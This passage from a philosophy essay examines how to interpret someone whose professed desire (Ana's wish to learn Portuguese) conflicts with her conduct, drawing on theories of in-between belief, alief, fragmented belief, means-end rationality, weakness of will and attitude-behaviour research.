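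Curry relies on Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation: dependence, where one event wouldn't have happened without another, and production, where one event helps to generate another, as a cog does in a machine. His example is a niece who freely confesses to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. The confession depends on the belief, but people can say so without picturing the belief as a cog. They may be fitting the confession into a pattern in how the girl acts, thinks and feels, as Gilbert Ryle thought they were.

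Most children can explicitly attribute false beliefs to others from about the age of four. This ability correlates with reasoning about how things could have gone differently, but such reasoning fits dependence at least as well as production. Curry knows of no experiment in this field designed to test whether people take beliefs to be inner causes. He thinks Bertram Malle's studies of how people explain behaviour favour Ryle. People cite reasons for intentional actions and mere causes for accidents, and someone who asks why Patrick walked to the fridge wants to know his purpose, not what moved his legs. But a purpose might also be an inner cause, so Malle's results don't settle the question.

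Curry's argument concerns what ordinary people mean, and he allows that Fodor may be right about how minds work. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that a scientific account of belief "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. Suppose scientists found in Ana exactly the same inner state that leads other people to take evening classes, but she still stayed home for the next forty Tuesdays. The scientists would conclude that she wants to learn Portuguese. If Curry is right, her sister could accept everything they had discovered about Ana's brain and still deny that Ana wants to learn Portuguese, because the sister's claim was about how Ana lives.

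## The view that the truth may lie between having and lacking an attitude

Ana's sister and the scientists who examined Ana's brain both treat "Does Ana want to learn Portuguese?" as a yes-or-no question. Several philosophers think neither answer describes someone whose words and actions conflict for a long time. They think the interpreter should instead say, for example, that Ana is partway between having the desire and lacking it, that an automatic reaction is getting in its way, or that she has it for some purposes and not for others. Most of this work is about belief, so applying it to Ana means extending it to desire.

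The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same event. Suppose that at six o'clock on the forty-first Tuesday, a colleague stops at Ana's desk, says he is driving to the class, and offers her a lift.

### Matching half a profile

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when a white student does, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is clever. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

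Schwitzgebel takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions, and he uses an example from Gilbert Ryle to show how varied they are. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, and warn other skaters. Some gaps in the cluster don't matter, since a skater who doesn't warn others because he would enjoy watching them fall in still believes the ice is thin. But there has to be a limit to such excuses, so some people have only part of the cluster and no excuse for lacking the rest. Juliet is one of them, and Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes in racial equality of intelligence or that she doesn't.

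He compares Juliet to a computer that tends to crash only after a print job. Its owner can tell a child who wants to play games on it that it is stable, and tell a friend who wants to print a dissertation that it isn't. A careful answer would describe when it crashes. Similarly, someone wondering which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a black student advising another about Juliet's course can say that she doesn't.

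Schwitzgebel considers several ways of keeping a simple answer about what Juliet believes. Going by what she says leaves out most of what matters to her students, and going by how she treats them leaves out what she would conclude after thinking it over. Darrell Rowbottom proposes that her confidence rises and falls with her surroundings, a view he defends further in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* Schwitzgebel asks what she would then believe while mowing the lawn, with nobody of any race in sight or in mind. He adds that she can react both ways at once, as when she agrees with the conclusion of a black student's essay in favour of equality but gives it too low a grade.

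Schwitzgebel also argues on practical grounds that if sincere judgement were enough for belief, people could think themselves free of racism as soon as they had the right opinions. He uses himself as an example. He says his family matters more to him than his work, but he leaves home early, comes back late, and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's successes at school. Asked whether he really believes that family is more important, he answers "kind of". This is a good reason for people to look at how they live, but discomfort doesn't make a description more accurate. Schwitzgebel would not be troubled by this objection, since he thinks there are only better and worse ways of conceptualising the world, given our values and the facts. His more persuasive point is that every major theory of belief allows for partial cases. An inner state can fill part of a causal role,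 and a person's behaviour can partly fit an interpretation.

On a cluster account of desire, the interpreter has to decide whether Ana has enough of the typical features to count as having the desire. Schwitzgebel's interpreter can leave that question open and report which features she has and which she lacks. She speaks sincerely and feels the pang, but she doesn't study, and she plans her Tuesdays as if there were no class.

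However, the interpreter cannot use the phrase "in between" to predict whether Ana will accept the lift, and has to rely on the detailed report instead. If, according to that report, she usually agrees to things in company and drops them when she is alone, the interpreter should expect her to get into the car.

### The glass walkway

In 2007 a horseshoe-shaped walkway with a glass floor opened 4,000 feet above the bottom of the Grand Canyon. A reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, points out that nobody would step onto the glass if they had the slightest doubt that it would hold. The visitor believed she was safe, but she also had what Gendler calls an "alief", whose content was roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

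An alief is a set of associations that something in a person's mind or surroundings activates automatically. On the walkway, it links the sight of a drop, a feeling of fear, and a physical readiness to retreat. A belief leads to action only together with a desire, whereas an alief prompts the movement directly. It doesn't always determine what people do, and many visitors walk to the middle.

Gendler argues that none of the usual explanations covers such cases. She once flew to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet so that she could put the cash in it. She can't have forgotten that it was at home, because she was saying so. The cases also don't look like caution about a small risk. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and a colleague,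 people watched sugar being poured into two bottles and chose which one to label as sodium cyanide. They were then reluctant to eat from that bottle, although they had every reason to know that it contained sugar.

Suppose Ana had a miserable time at school, and rows of desks still make her feel ashamed and want to leave. She needn't think anything bad would happen in the class, as someone with an ordinary fear would. She wants to learn and believes the teacher is kind, but she has an alief that works against both attitudes. On this account, she may well accept the lift while she is in her office, where nothing looks like a classroom, and then become reluctant when she sees the school. Reassuring her would do little good, but it might help a lot to hold the lesson in somebody's kitchen.

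Gendler suggests in a footnote that desire may have a similar counterpart, which she would call "cesire", though she doesn't say what it would be. If there is one, it could reverse the diagnosis. Ana's brightening at the mention of Lisbon might be the automatic reaction, and her evenings at home might show what she wants.

Alief explains a momentary flinch better than it explains Ana's forty weeks of not going to class. She never gets as far as the classroom door, where an automatic reaction might turn her back, and if she buys a cinema ticket on Sunday for Tuesday, she is planning on the basis of beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel agrees that the frightened visitor believes the glass is solid, but he thinks Juliet is different. The visitor's reactions conflict with her belief in only one narrow respect, while Juliet's conflict with what she says she believes in her judgements about one person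 after another. He also doubts that automatic responses and considered beliefs differ as much as Gendler thinks. Automatic responses can adapt quickly, and a driver who starts using a new car park may immediately turn the right way out of the office without thinking. Considered beliefs can also resist evidence, and many liberals would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence went against it.

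### An atlas instead of a map

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If he is asked which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. He uses a different sensible picture of the town in each place, so he never acts as if Princeton had an impossible shape. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan follows Seth Yalcin in suggesting that we have an atlas, with different maps for different situations.

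Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn this into a method. They describe a man called Jack who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but can't come up with her name when asked who lives in 23-H, even though both answers require the same information. To predict what Jack will do, an interpreter has to list the information he can use for each purpose. Elga and Rayo call this list an access table.

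Their example of two witnesses shows why a belief attribution has to include a purpose. One witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. The other picks out beardless men, but describes a bearded one to the artist. Both are "confused about the beard", and both can be said to believe that he had a beard and believe that he didn't, yet the police should expect opposite things from them. We can tell them apart only by saying what each believes *for the purpose of* recognising a face or describing one. Calling them "in between" would be just as uninformative on its own, but Schwitzgebel also wants the interpreter to give the details. Elga and Rayo use his account as a rule of thumb for when it is appropriate to attribute a belief without mentioning a purpose. Egan leaves open how different the two approaches are.

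Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which Ron plays expert chess while giving the people around him sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One set of beliefs guides his moves and another guides his advice at the same time and place, so knowing when and where someone acts isn't enough to tell which beliefs guide the action.

For a desire like Ana's, values have to vary with the purpose too. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, gives the example of someone who decides to eat a cake by considering only how delicious it is, and not her health. The expected utility of an action *a* in choice situation *c* would then be

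EU_c(*a*) = Σ P_c(*s*) × V_c(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the ways *s* that things might be, P_c(*s*) is how likely *s* is according to the beliefs she is using in *c*, and V_c(*a*, *s*) is how good *a* would be in *s* by the values she is using there. Suppose that over lunch an evening's progress in Portuguese is worth 8 to Ana and an evening at home is worth 5, but that at the end of a working day the progress is worth only 2. She will sign up at lunch and stay at home that night, and each time she will make the better choice by the values she is using. Egan adds that such a person may still have gone wrong, because she didn't bring the right values to the decision.

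Whether she accepts the lift then depends on what her colleague's question brings to mind. If talking to colleagues is what makes Portuguese matter to her, he has made it matter at the moment of choosing, and she should say yes. A poster by the lift doors might not have the same effect.

### How a mind could come to be divided

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, offers an explanation of how people can fail to act on what they know. People can hold only about six items in short-term memory, and he argues that a belief has to be there to influence what they do. The rest of their knowledge is in long-term memory, grouped by subject. In his example, Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and lights a match to look inside. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, but he has stored that fact with ways of starting fires, and he is thinking of the match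 as a source of light.

One might say instead that Smith briefly stopped believing that the match had a flame. Cherniak replies that we would then have to describe people as constantly changing their minds, back and forth, whenever a careless action came between two sensible ones. He also thinks that memory ought to have compartments. Nobody has time to search everything they know before each decision, so a person who never made Smith's kind of mistake would have to think too slowly to act well. (Davidson divided the mind as well, but to explain how people can act against their own better judgement.)

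People connect beliefs more reliably when they have them in mind together, which suggests a way to test the mechanism. The psychologist William McGuire used the term "Socratic effect" for a related phenomenon, in which asking people to state their beliefs on connected subjects tends to make those beliefs more consistent. So the colleague could ask Ana at six o'clock what she would like to learn, when the class starts and what she is doing that evening. If she then leaves for the class, that supports Cherniak's explanation. If she answers all three questions correctly and goes home, separate storage can't explain her absence. An interpreter could still say that she remembered the desire but it didn't matter to her at that hour. That explanation relies on divided values, which Cherniak's account of memory supports much less.

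### Whether these answers fit any behaviour

An interpreter who can always add another purpose seems able to explain anything. Egan raises this objection against his own side and says it becomes more pressing once values can vary as well as beliefs. Since Ana either goes or stays at home each week, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible records of forty Tuesdays. An access table with a separate row for every Tuesday can fit any of them, even if the record comes from the machine that wanders around town at random.

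A table with two rows is much more restrictive. Suppose the interpreter sorts Tuesdays by whether Ana had lunch with her Brazilian colleague, with one row for each kind. Only four records would fit: she always goes, never goes, goes only after those lunches, or goes only when there was no lunch. If her attendance did follow the lunches, that would be impressive, provided he had chosen the rows in advance, because somebody who tries enough ways of sorting forty evenings will find one that works.

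Elga and Rayo accept that very fine rows would turn a table into a list of what the person does. They want rows fine enough to cover as much of her rational behaviour as possible but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the interpreter's judgement. Other philosophers require the divisions to match the way a mind stores information. Elga and Rayo reject that requirement because they want to be able to attribute the same information to creatures whose minds work very differently. Egan calls the choice of constraints an open and urgent question.

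The best defence is that a good table lets us predict which situations will bring out which response. Jack's answers to two questions let us predict that he could deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden but couldn't greet her by name through the door of 23-H. We can't yet make such predictions about Ana, because we have seen only that she speaks warmly about Portuguese and stays at home on Tuesdays. Saying that "she wants to learn it for the purpose of conversation but not for the purpose of planning her evenings" just restates the problem. The interpreter has to predict something new, such as whether she would use a language app at lunch or join a class on Saturdays. He can't simply look up the answer. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that earlier psychological theories have not explained when a particular belief will influence behaviour. Anyone who explains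 a language model's changing answers by the wording of the question must likewise predict which wordings will bring out which answers.

An interpreter who appeals to alief has to predict how Ana will react in other situations, as he did when he blamed a fear of classrooms. If desks are the trigger, she should also be uneasy at a parents' evening.

If she turns down the lift, the kitchen lesson, the app and the Saturday class, talking about Portuguese is the only purpose left for which she wants to learn it. The method still allows us to say that she wants to learn it for that purpose, but it is less misleading to say that she enjoys talking about Portuguese.

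Dividing the mind into compartments also doesn't help us understand someone whose behaviour makes no sense anywhere. Cherniak thinks that a few large, sharply separated compartments would begin to look like separate people, and that a great many small ones would leave only unrelated fragments. If an interpreter needs a new compartment for everything Ana does, he is no longer interpreting a believer.

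## Can someone want an end, know the means and still not take them?

Suppose Ana wants to learn Portuguese, believes she won't learn it without the class, has a free evening, and stays at home. Some philosophers think this is impossible. If they are right, an interpreter who finds her at home must always conclude that she doesn't want to learn or doesn't believe she needs the class, rather than that she is irrational. The revealed-preference view implies this by definition. Davidson, Stich and the representationalists disagree about how soon to call someone irrational, but their views all require such failures to be possible.

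### Wanting and intending

Merely wanting something commits a person to very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a BMW but doesn't intend to work at the kind of job that would pay for one. That person isn't being incoherent. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, imagines someone who values world peace but thinks the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be absurd to tell her that she must either start killing or stop valuing peace.

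Intending an end is different, because someone who intends it has settled on bringing it about. The means-end norm therefore applies to intentions. It forbids anyone to do all of the following at the same time:

- intend E;
- believe that she will achieve E only if she now intends M;
- not intend M.

If I(E) stands for intending E and B(…) for believing something, the norm is

¬[I(E) ∧ B(E only if I(M)) ∧ ¬I(M)]

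The norm doesn't require a traveller who intends to reach Alaska to intend to fly there if she thinks she could go by sea. Nor does it require a dentist who believes that pulling a tooth will cause pain to intend the pain. A man who intends to stay in power, and believes he must kill his rival to do so, can satisfy the norm by giving up power, so it doesn't imply that he ought to commit murder.

The word "now" matters most for Ana. Suppose that in January she really does settle on learning Portuguese by Christmas, and thinks the class is the only way. On the first Tuesday she stays at home. She hasn't yet broken the norm, because what she believes necessary is only to

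start on Tuesday 1, or Tuesday 2, or … or Tuesday 40

and she can go on intending that while she watches television. The same is true on the second Tuesday, and the thirtieth. She breaks the norm only if she reaches the last date on which she could start, still intends to learn, and doesn't intend to go. So forty missed classes may include just one case of means-end failure, or none. Finlay makes the same point about a smoker who has resolved to give up. One more cigarette today is compatible with giving up tomorrow, which is partly why the habit is so hard to break.

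To get a clear case, suppose the teacher has announced that nobody may join after tonight. Ana knows this, and she stays at home.

### A rule that nobody could break

On a common view, someone who doesn't take the means to an end either doesn't really want the end or is mistaken about the means. Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that this view leaves no room for a norm of taking the means to one's ends. In her example, which resembles Williams's man with the petrol, a woman makes a martini with white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. Her will is not at fault, since her action makes sense given what she believes. If every apparent failure were like this, or showed that a desire was missing, nobody could ever break the norm, judged by her own beliefs and desires. The supposed norm would only describe how people's beliefs about means affect what they do.

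"You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would then be a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. Korsgaard adds that behaviour isn't rational just because we can predict it accurately. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, nobody would conclude that reason required them to.

Her own account, in Korsgaard (1997), *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, is that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means to it. Someone can fail to live up to that commitment and still will the end. In Korsgaard (2024), *How We Can Be Free*, she says that an attempt at willing can fail by the standards that define willing. She compares principles of reason to English grammar, which guides anyone who speaks English. A speaker can make a grammatical mistake and still be speaking English, and Ana could likewise stay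 at home tonight and still be committed to learning Portuguese.

The argument against the common view is good, but it shows only that if people are subject to a means-end norm, they must be able to break it. Someone who thinks people can't break it may conclude instead that there is no such norm.

### Finlay's dilemma

Finlay draws that conclusion. He agrees with Korsgaard that a norm must be possible to violate, and adds that it must be reasonable to expect people to follow it. He argues that no version of the means-end norm meets both conditions. People can easily break a version that applies to everything they desire, but the example of world peace shows that it is unreasonable. A version that binds people to their past resolutions is unreasonable too, since a mother who resolved as a child never to make her own children eat vegetables may now insist that they do. A version about present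 intentions is reasonable, but Finlay thinks nobody can break it.

Finlay first claims that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about. To intend "whatever means are necessary" is to intend the same thing, so anyone who intends the end must intend the necessary means under that description. But it doesn't immediately follow that she intends the particular act she believes necessary. A man who turns on a light to avoid treading on a kitten may know that he is also startling a fish, but he doesn't intend to startle it. Finlay replies that the man thinks the light, unlike the fish's alarm, will enable him to see the kitten. As long as he thinks so, his efforts to do what is necessary will be efforts to get the light on.

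Finlay then supposes that the smoker has vowed never to smoke again after a particular moment. Finlay can't imagine him lighting a cigarette after that moment while still intending to keep the vow. Finlay thinks he must have abandoned it, perhaps in favour of "this will be the last", or be fooling himself that the deadline hasn't passed in the Pacific time zone. Korsgaard's example is a woman who wills to conquer her fear of roller coasters but walks away from one in terror. To Finlay, she no longer seems resolved to ride.

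If he is right, Ana no longer intends to learn Portuguese by Christmas once she knowingly lets the last chance go. But she may still *want* to learn it, as the smoker may still wish he were free of cigarettes. So even a philosopher who thinks means-end failure is impossible has to conclude from Ana's absence only that she lacks the intention, not that she lacks the desire.

The weak point in the argument is its last step. Finlay says an intention involves a disposition to keep one's efforts directed at a goal, but dispositions don't always show themselves, as the packed glass illustrated. John Broome gives an extreme example. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a clear case of irrationality,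 but it is clear only because Broome stipulates that the man intends to live. A firefighter watching from the street would have to infer the man's intention from his behavior, and his singing would be strong evidence that he didn't intend to live.

A shorter lapse makes a better counterexample. If the man sang for three seconds and then jumped, it would be odd to say that he had given up his intention to live and then formed it again. Finlay considers a similar worry about intentions that people overlook for a moment, and suggests that people may not have those intentions while they overlook them. On that view, people's intentions would come and go with every distraction, much as Smith's beliefs about matches would have had to. It is simpler to say that an intention can survive a brief failure to act on it, though this doesn't show that someone can have an intention they never act on.

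### Whether a norm must be breakable

Korsgaard and Finlay both assume that a norm applies to people only if they can violate it. Douglas Lavin examined this assumption in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004). According to Fix's *The Error Condition* (2019), Lavin saw a problem for theories like Korsgaard's, which hold that being able to act is partly being able to follow certain principles. If the assumption is right, being able to act would also be partly being able to violate those principles. People would then exercise their ability to act as much by violating the principles as by following them.

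Fix's answer is that error is an imperfection in an action, not the product of a further ability. Someone who can speak English can make mistakes in English, but she has no separate skill of making them. This is a useful warning to interpreters against looking for a hidden purpose behind every failure. Ana may have stayed at home without aiming to.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains the norm by what people who intend something must believe. He thinks nobody can intend to do something without believing it possible. If Ana still intends to learn Portuguese by Christmas, and is aware of what she does and doesn't intend, she has three beliefs:

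- It is possible that I will learn Portuguese by Christmas.
- It is possible only if I intend to go tonight.
- I don't intend to go tonight.

These beliefs can't all be true, so Ana's fault is at least partly an inconsistency in what she believes. That makes means-end failure much less mysterious, because people often have inconsistent beliefs. We could also ask Ana at half past six whether she will learn Portuguese this year. If she says there is no chance now, she doesn't intend to, though she may still want to. If she says "of course", she has stated a belief that conflicts with her others.

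The test isn't conclusive, because people may not notice that they have failed to form an intention. Richard Holton also questions the link between intending to do something and believing you will do it, using Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to. If such a man intends to hold out, Ana could intend to learn Portuguese even if she sees no real prospect of learning it.

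### Acting against one's own judgement

Ana could also fail by her own standards without breaking the means-end norm. Wallace imagines deciding to buy a bottle of rum while thinking he really shouldn't. The first shop is closed and the second has run out, but he keeps going. He pursues the means as he should, but by his own judgment he has chosen the wrong end. This is what philosophers have usually meant by weakness of will, or akrasia. Ana may be weak-willed in this sense if she thinks it would be best to go to the class but has never settled on going.

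In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Davidson set out three claims that all seem true but also seem inconsistent:

1. If someone wants to do A more than she wants to do B, and believes she is free to do either, she will do A if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do A than B, she wants to do A more than she wants to do B.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their judgement of what it would be better to do.

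Davidson kept all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. When Ana judges that, all things considered, it would be better to go, she is relating a conclusion to the reasons for it. One can write this as

pf(going is better than staying, *e*)

where *e* is everything she takes to be relevant and "pf" is short for "prima facie". The unconditional judgement that going is better doesn't follow logically. In the same way, a falling barometer may make rain likely, but someone who also knows other facts about the weather may rightly expect a dry day. So Ana can judge that going is better in the light of all her reasons, judge unconditionally that staying is better, and stay. Davidson took the second claim to be about unconditional judgements, so the three claims are consistent. Ana's mistake is that she breaks what he called the principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best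 on the basis of all the available reasons.

This removes the contradiction, but it means that whenever Ana intentionally stays at home, the interpreter must suppose that she judged staying to be better. Often the only evidence for this judgement will be that she stayed. Wallace's view is more natural. He thinks people can choose one thing while believing that another would be better, because choosing is not a kind of judging. He points out that "I really ought to do x, but I'm going to do y instead" is not paradoxical, whereas "P is true, but I don't believe it" is. If Ana says from the sofa that she really ought to be in class, she sounds candid, and we don't need to suppose that she also judged staying to be better.

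Davidson still had to explain why anyone would set aside the principle of continence. Ana's wish for a quiet evening is a reason to stay at home, but she has already weighed it against her other reasons, and it gives her no reason to ignore the result. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he argued that a wish can *cause* someone to ignore her own conclusion without being a reason to ignore it. This is easy to understand between two people. If a gardener grows a beautiful flower to tempt a neighbour into the garden, the gardener's wish causes the visit but isn't the neighbour's reason for coming. Davidson thought that for something similar to happen within one person, the mind must have partly independent parts, each containing beliefs and desires that largely make sense together.

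Cherniak's compartments explain how people fail to connect things they know, while Davidson divides the mind to explain how someone can make the connection and disregard it. But an interpreter who divides Ana's mind this way needs evidence for each part. Her forty evenings at home are good evidence of a part that likes quiet evenings, but no evidence of another part that wants to learn Portuguese.

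### Giving up too easily

In "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), Holton argues that philosophers have misidentified weakness of will, which is giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to resist inclinations she expects to have later. Wallace's rum buyer acts against his judgement, but Holton wouldn't call him weak-willed if he had made no resolution to stay sober, and the buyer's persistence even suggests a strong will.

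Holton's account also covers people who change their judgement under temptation, telling themselves that it's all right to have one more drink. When they drink, they aren't acting against their judgement, but they may have abandoned a resolution they should have kept. Holton can therefore accept much of what Finlay says. Perhaps the smoker no longer intends to quit when he lights the cigarette, but on Holton's account he is still weak because he dropped that intention so easily.

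Whether Ana gave up *too* readily depends on which obstacles her resolution was meant to overcome. If she resolved in January to go to class even when tired, being tired on Tuesday is no reason to reconsider, because she had already planned for it. If her daughter has a fever, it is reasonable to stay at home.

### Weakness or a change of mind

Regret is the most obvious sign of weakness. Joseph Raz, whom Finlay quotes, argues that not pursuing the means shows that someone lacks an end only if she also feels no conflict, guilt or remorse. Finlay replies that people can feel all of these about ends they merely desire, or think they ought to have adopted. He seems to be right. Ana's regret is evidence that she wants to speak Portuguese, or thinks she should, but she could feel it without ever having intended to learn.

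Excuses may be more revealing. Korsgaard thinks that when an addict tells himself that taking the drug just this once will do no harm, he has usually made up this belief to hide a failure of will from himself, rather than been misled by it. She compares him to someone who acts on a post-hypnotic suggestion and, when asked why, invents a plausible reason. If Ana says afterwards that the class was probably full, the interpreter shouldn't conclude too quickly that she believed this at six o'clock. Someone who has simply changed her mind has less need of excuses, though she may still offer one to be polite. An excuse Ana made when nobody had asked would therefore be stronger evidence that she hadn't changed her mind.

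Self-binding, which economists have also studied in the field, is stronger evidence. If Ana gives her sister €100 to keep if Ana misses class, she is trying to control her own later choice, which makes sense only if she wants to go and suspects that she won't. What she does afterwards helps distinguish weakness from a change of mind. If she has changed her mind, she will probably ask for her money back and cancel the arrangement, whereas if she was weak, she may lose the money and propose the same terms for next week.

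Renewed attempts are also good evidence, particularly if Ana learns from the earlier ones. A person who keeps falling asleep on the sofa after work might start going to class straight from the office. If Ana promises to try again but never changes her plan, she may not be trying to solve the problem.

Regret can last indefinitely, because it costs little and doesn't require an intention. The other signs are harder to sustain. After each failure, Ana has more reason to expect another. One simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the probability of success after *n* failures and no successes at

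1 / (*n* + 2)

This assumes that she started with no idea of her chances and that they are about the same every Tuesday. After forty failures it gives 1/42, or about 2.4%. The figure never reaches zero, so she can always believe going is possible, and Wallace's condition never rules out an intention to go. But he also thinks intentions matter partly because people plan around them, and nobody can plan much around a 2.4% chance. If Ana keeps handing over €100 on terms that have failed forty times, the interpreter may suspect that she likes the gesture, or that she wants to give her sister money.

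Korsgaard argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always diverted her, "then I never really will an end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives people no reason to obey the means-end norm on any particular occasion, since one lapse doesn't threaten anybody's status as an agent. The objection to her explanation of the norm is convincing, but the same point helps us interpret people, because someone can have an intention and lapse once but can't have it and fail every time. Korsgaard was writing about a person's whole will, but the point also seems to hold for a single end. If nothing Ana does or plans ever depends on her learning Portuguese, we have no reason to say that she has intended to learn it all along.

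She could still have formed forty separate intentions and given up each of them, since Holton's account sets no limit on how often this can happen. But the interpreter needs evidence from before each Tuesday evening that she had formed the intention. If every Sunday she turns down an invitation for Tuesday and puts a notebook in her bag, she probably means to go, even if every Tuesday she takes the notebook out again.

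## How often people act on what they say they want

The weight an interpreter should give one of Ana's missed Tuesdays depends on how often people who do mean to go to a class stay home anyway. No analysis of desire or intention supplies that number, but psychologists and economists have been trying to measure it, or something close to it, since the 1930s.

### LaPiere's hotels

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, and he expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away, but only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to all of them asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

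People often cite LaPiere's study as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this misreads him. LaPiere saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so in his view the hoteliers showed theirs when they handed over the room keys, and it was a mistake to expect a questionnaire to measure it.

LaPiere's comparison is also flawed because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) credits this point to a 1973 paper by Ronald Dillehay. A replication in 2012 only partly avoided the problem. Bed and breakfasts declined or ignored honeymoon requests more often when the email seemed to come from a man with a male partner. When the researchers made requests by telephone, every owner accepted every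 couple, but these were not the owners they had emailed.

### Campbell's hurdles

Donald Campbell, a psychologist, replied to LaPiere in 1963 that the hoteliers may not have been inconsistent. Refusing guests by letter is much easier than refusing two polite people standing at the desk with their luggage. A strongly prejudiced hotelier would refuse in both situations and an unprejudiced one in neither, while a moderately prejudiced one would refuse by letter but give way in person. Campbell thought of the two situations as hurdles of different heights, so someone whose attitude stayed the same could clear the low one but not the high one.

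The idea fits Ana well. Here are four things she might do, with the easiest on the left, and some patterns an interpreter might find.

| Says she'd like to learn | Uses a free app on the bus | Goes to the Tuesday class | Spends her holiday on a course in Lisbon | Does one steady desire explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | Yes, if it is very weak or absent |
| yes | no | no | no | Yes, if it is weak |
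| yes | yes | no | no | Yes, if it is moderate |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Yes, if it is strong |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Yes, if it is very strong |
| no | no | yes | no | No |
| yes | no | no | yes | No |

Four acts allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and only the first five rows are consistent in Campbell's sense. If Ana went to the class but wouldn't say that she wanted to learn, the interpreter would have to look for another motive, such as seeing the neighbour who never misses a week. If she took the course in Lisbon but never opened the app, she may just like Lisbon. If she speaks warmly of Portuguese and does nothing else, her pattern is consistent because she wants to learn it, but not much.

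Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, think the strict version is unrealistic, because a single slip would break the pattern. They prefer the Rasch model, which predicts only how likely each act is:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the strength of the person's attitude and δ is how hard the act is. Suppose Ana's θ is 0, saying she'd like to learn has a δ of −3, and going to the class has a δ of 3. She will say it 95% of the time when the subject comes up and go to the class about 5% of the time. If the weeks are independent, she has roughly a one in seven chance of missing all forty classes, even though her desire never changes.

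Campbell worried that an attitude inferred from someone's acts couldn't also explain them. Critics raise the same objection to revealed preference. Kaiser and Wilson address it by estimating the attitude from one set of acts and testing it on others. They also warn that researchers must check whether an act is about equally difficult for everyone. It may be harder for Ana if Tuesday is the only evening she has with her daughter.

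The few direct tests of Campbell's idea have had mixed results. In 2004 Ajzen and two colleagues asked people whether they would give money to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real payment. If Campbell was right, those who agreed only hypothetically should have had middling attitudes to giving. They were just as favourable as the people who agreed both times, and data on exercise gave a similar result. Florian Kaiser and his colleagues did find support for Campbell. They ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty and could predict fairly well how likely a given person was to do each one. Given these results, an interpreter can't assume that somebody who backs out at the hard step wants the thing less than somebody who goes through with it.

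### One act and a hundred acts

By the late 1960s psychologists had published at least 45 studies comparing people's attitudes with what they did, and the two were usually only weakly related. In one of the earliest, from 1937, students' attitudes to cheating had almost no connection with whether they cheated when they marked their own tests. Allan Wicker reviewed this work in 1969 and found that the correlation between attitude and action (0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they match perfectly) was rarely above 0.30. He came close to saying that people have no stable attitudes, which would mean that nobody's behaviour fits any set of beliefs and desires.

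Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen showed in 1974 that Wicker's conclusion didn't follow. They measured people's attitudes to religion and asked which of 100 religious acts they performed. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single act, but their correlation with the total across all 100 was between 0.61 and 0.71. Someone who thinks well of the church may show it by giving money, giving time or organising events. Seymour Epstein found much the same for personality traits in 1979. People's behaviour on one day was a poor guide to their behaviour on another, but averages over many days were stable, and personality questionnaires could predict them.

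A little algebra shows why adding acts together helps. If each of *k* acts has a correlation of ρ with the attitude, and a correlation of *r* with each of the other acts, then the correlation between the attitude and the total is

*k*ρ / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

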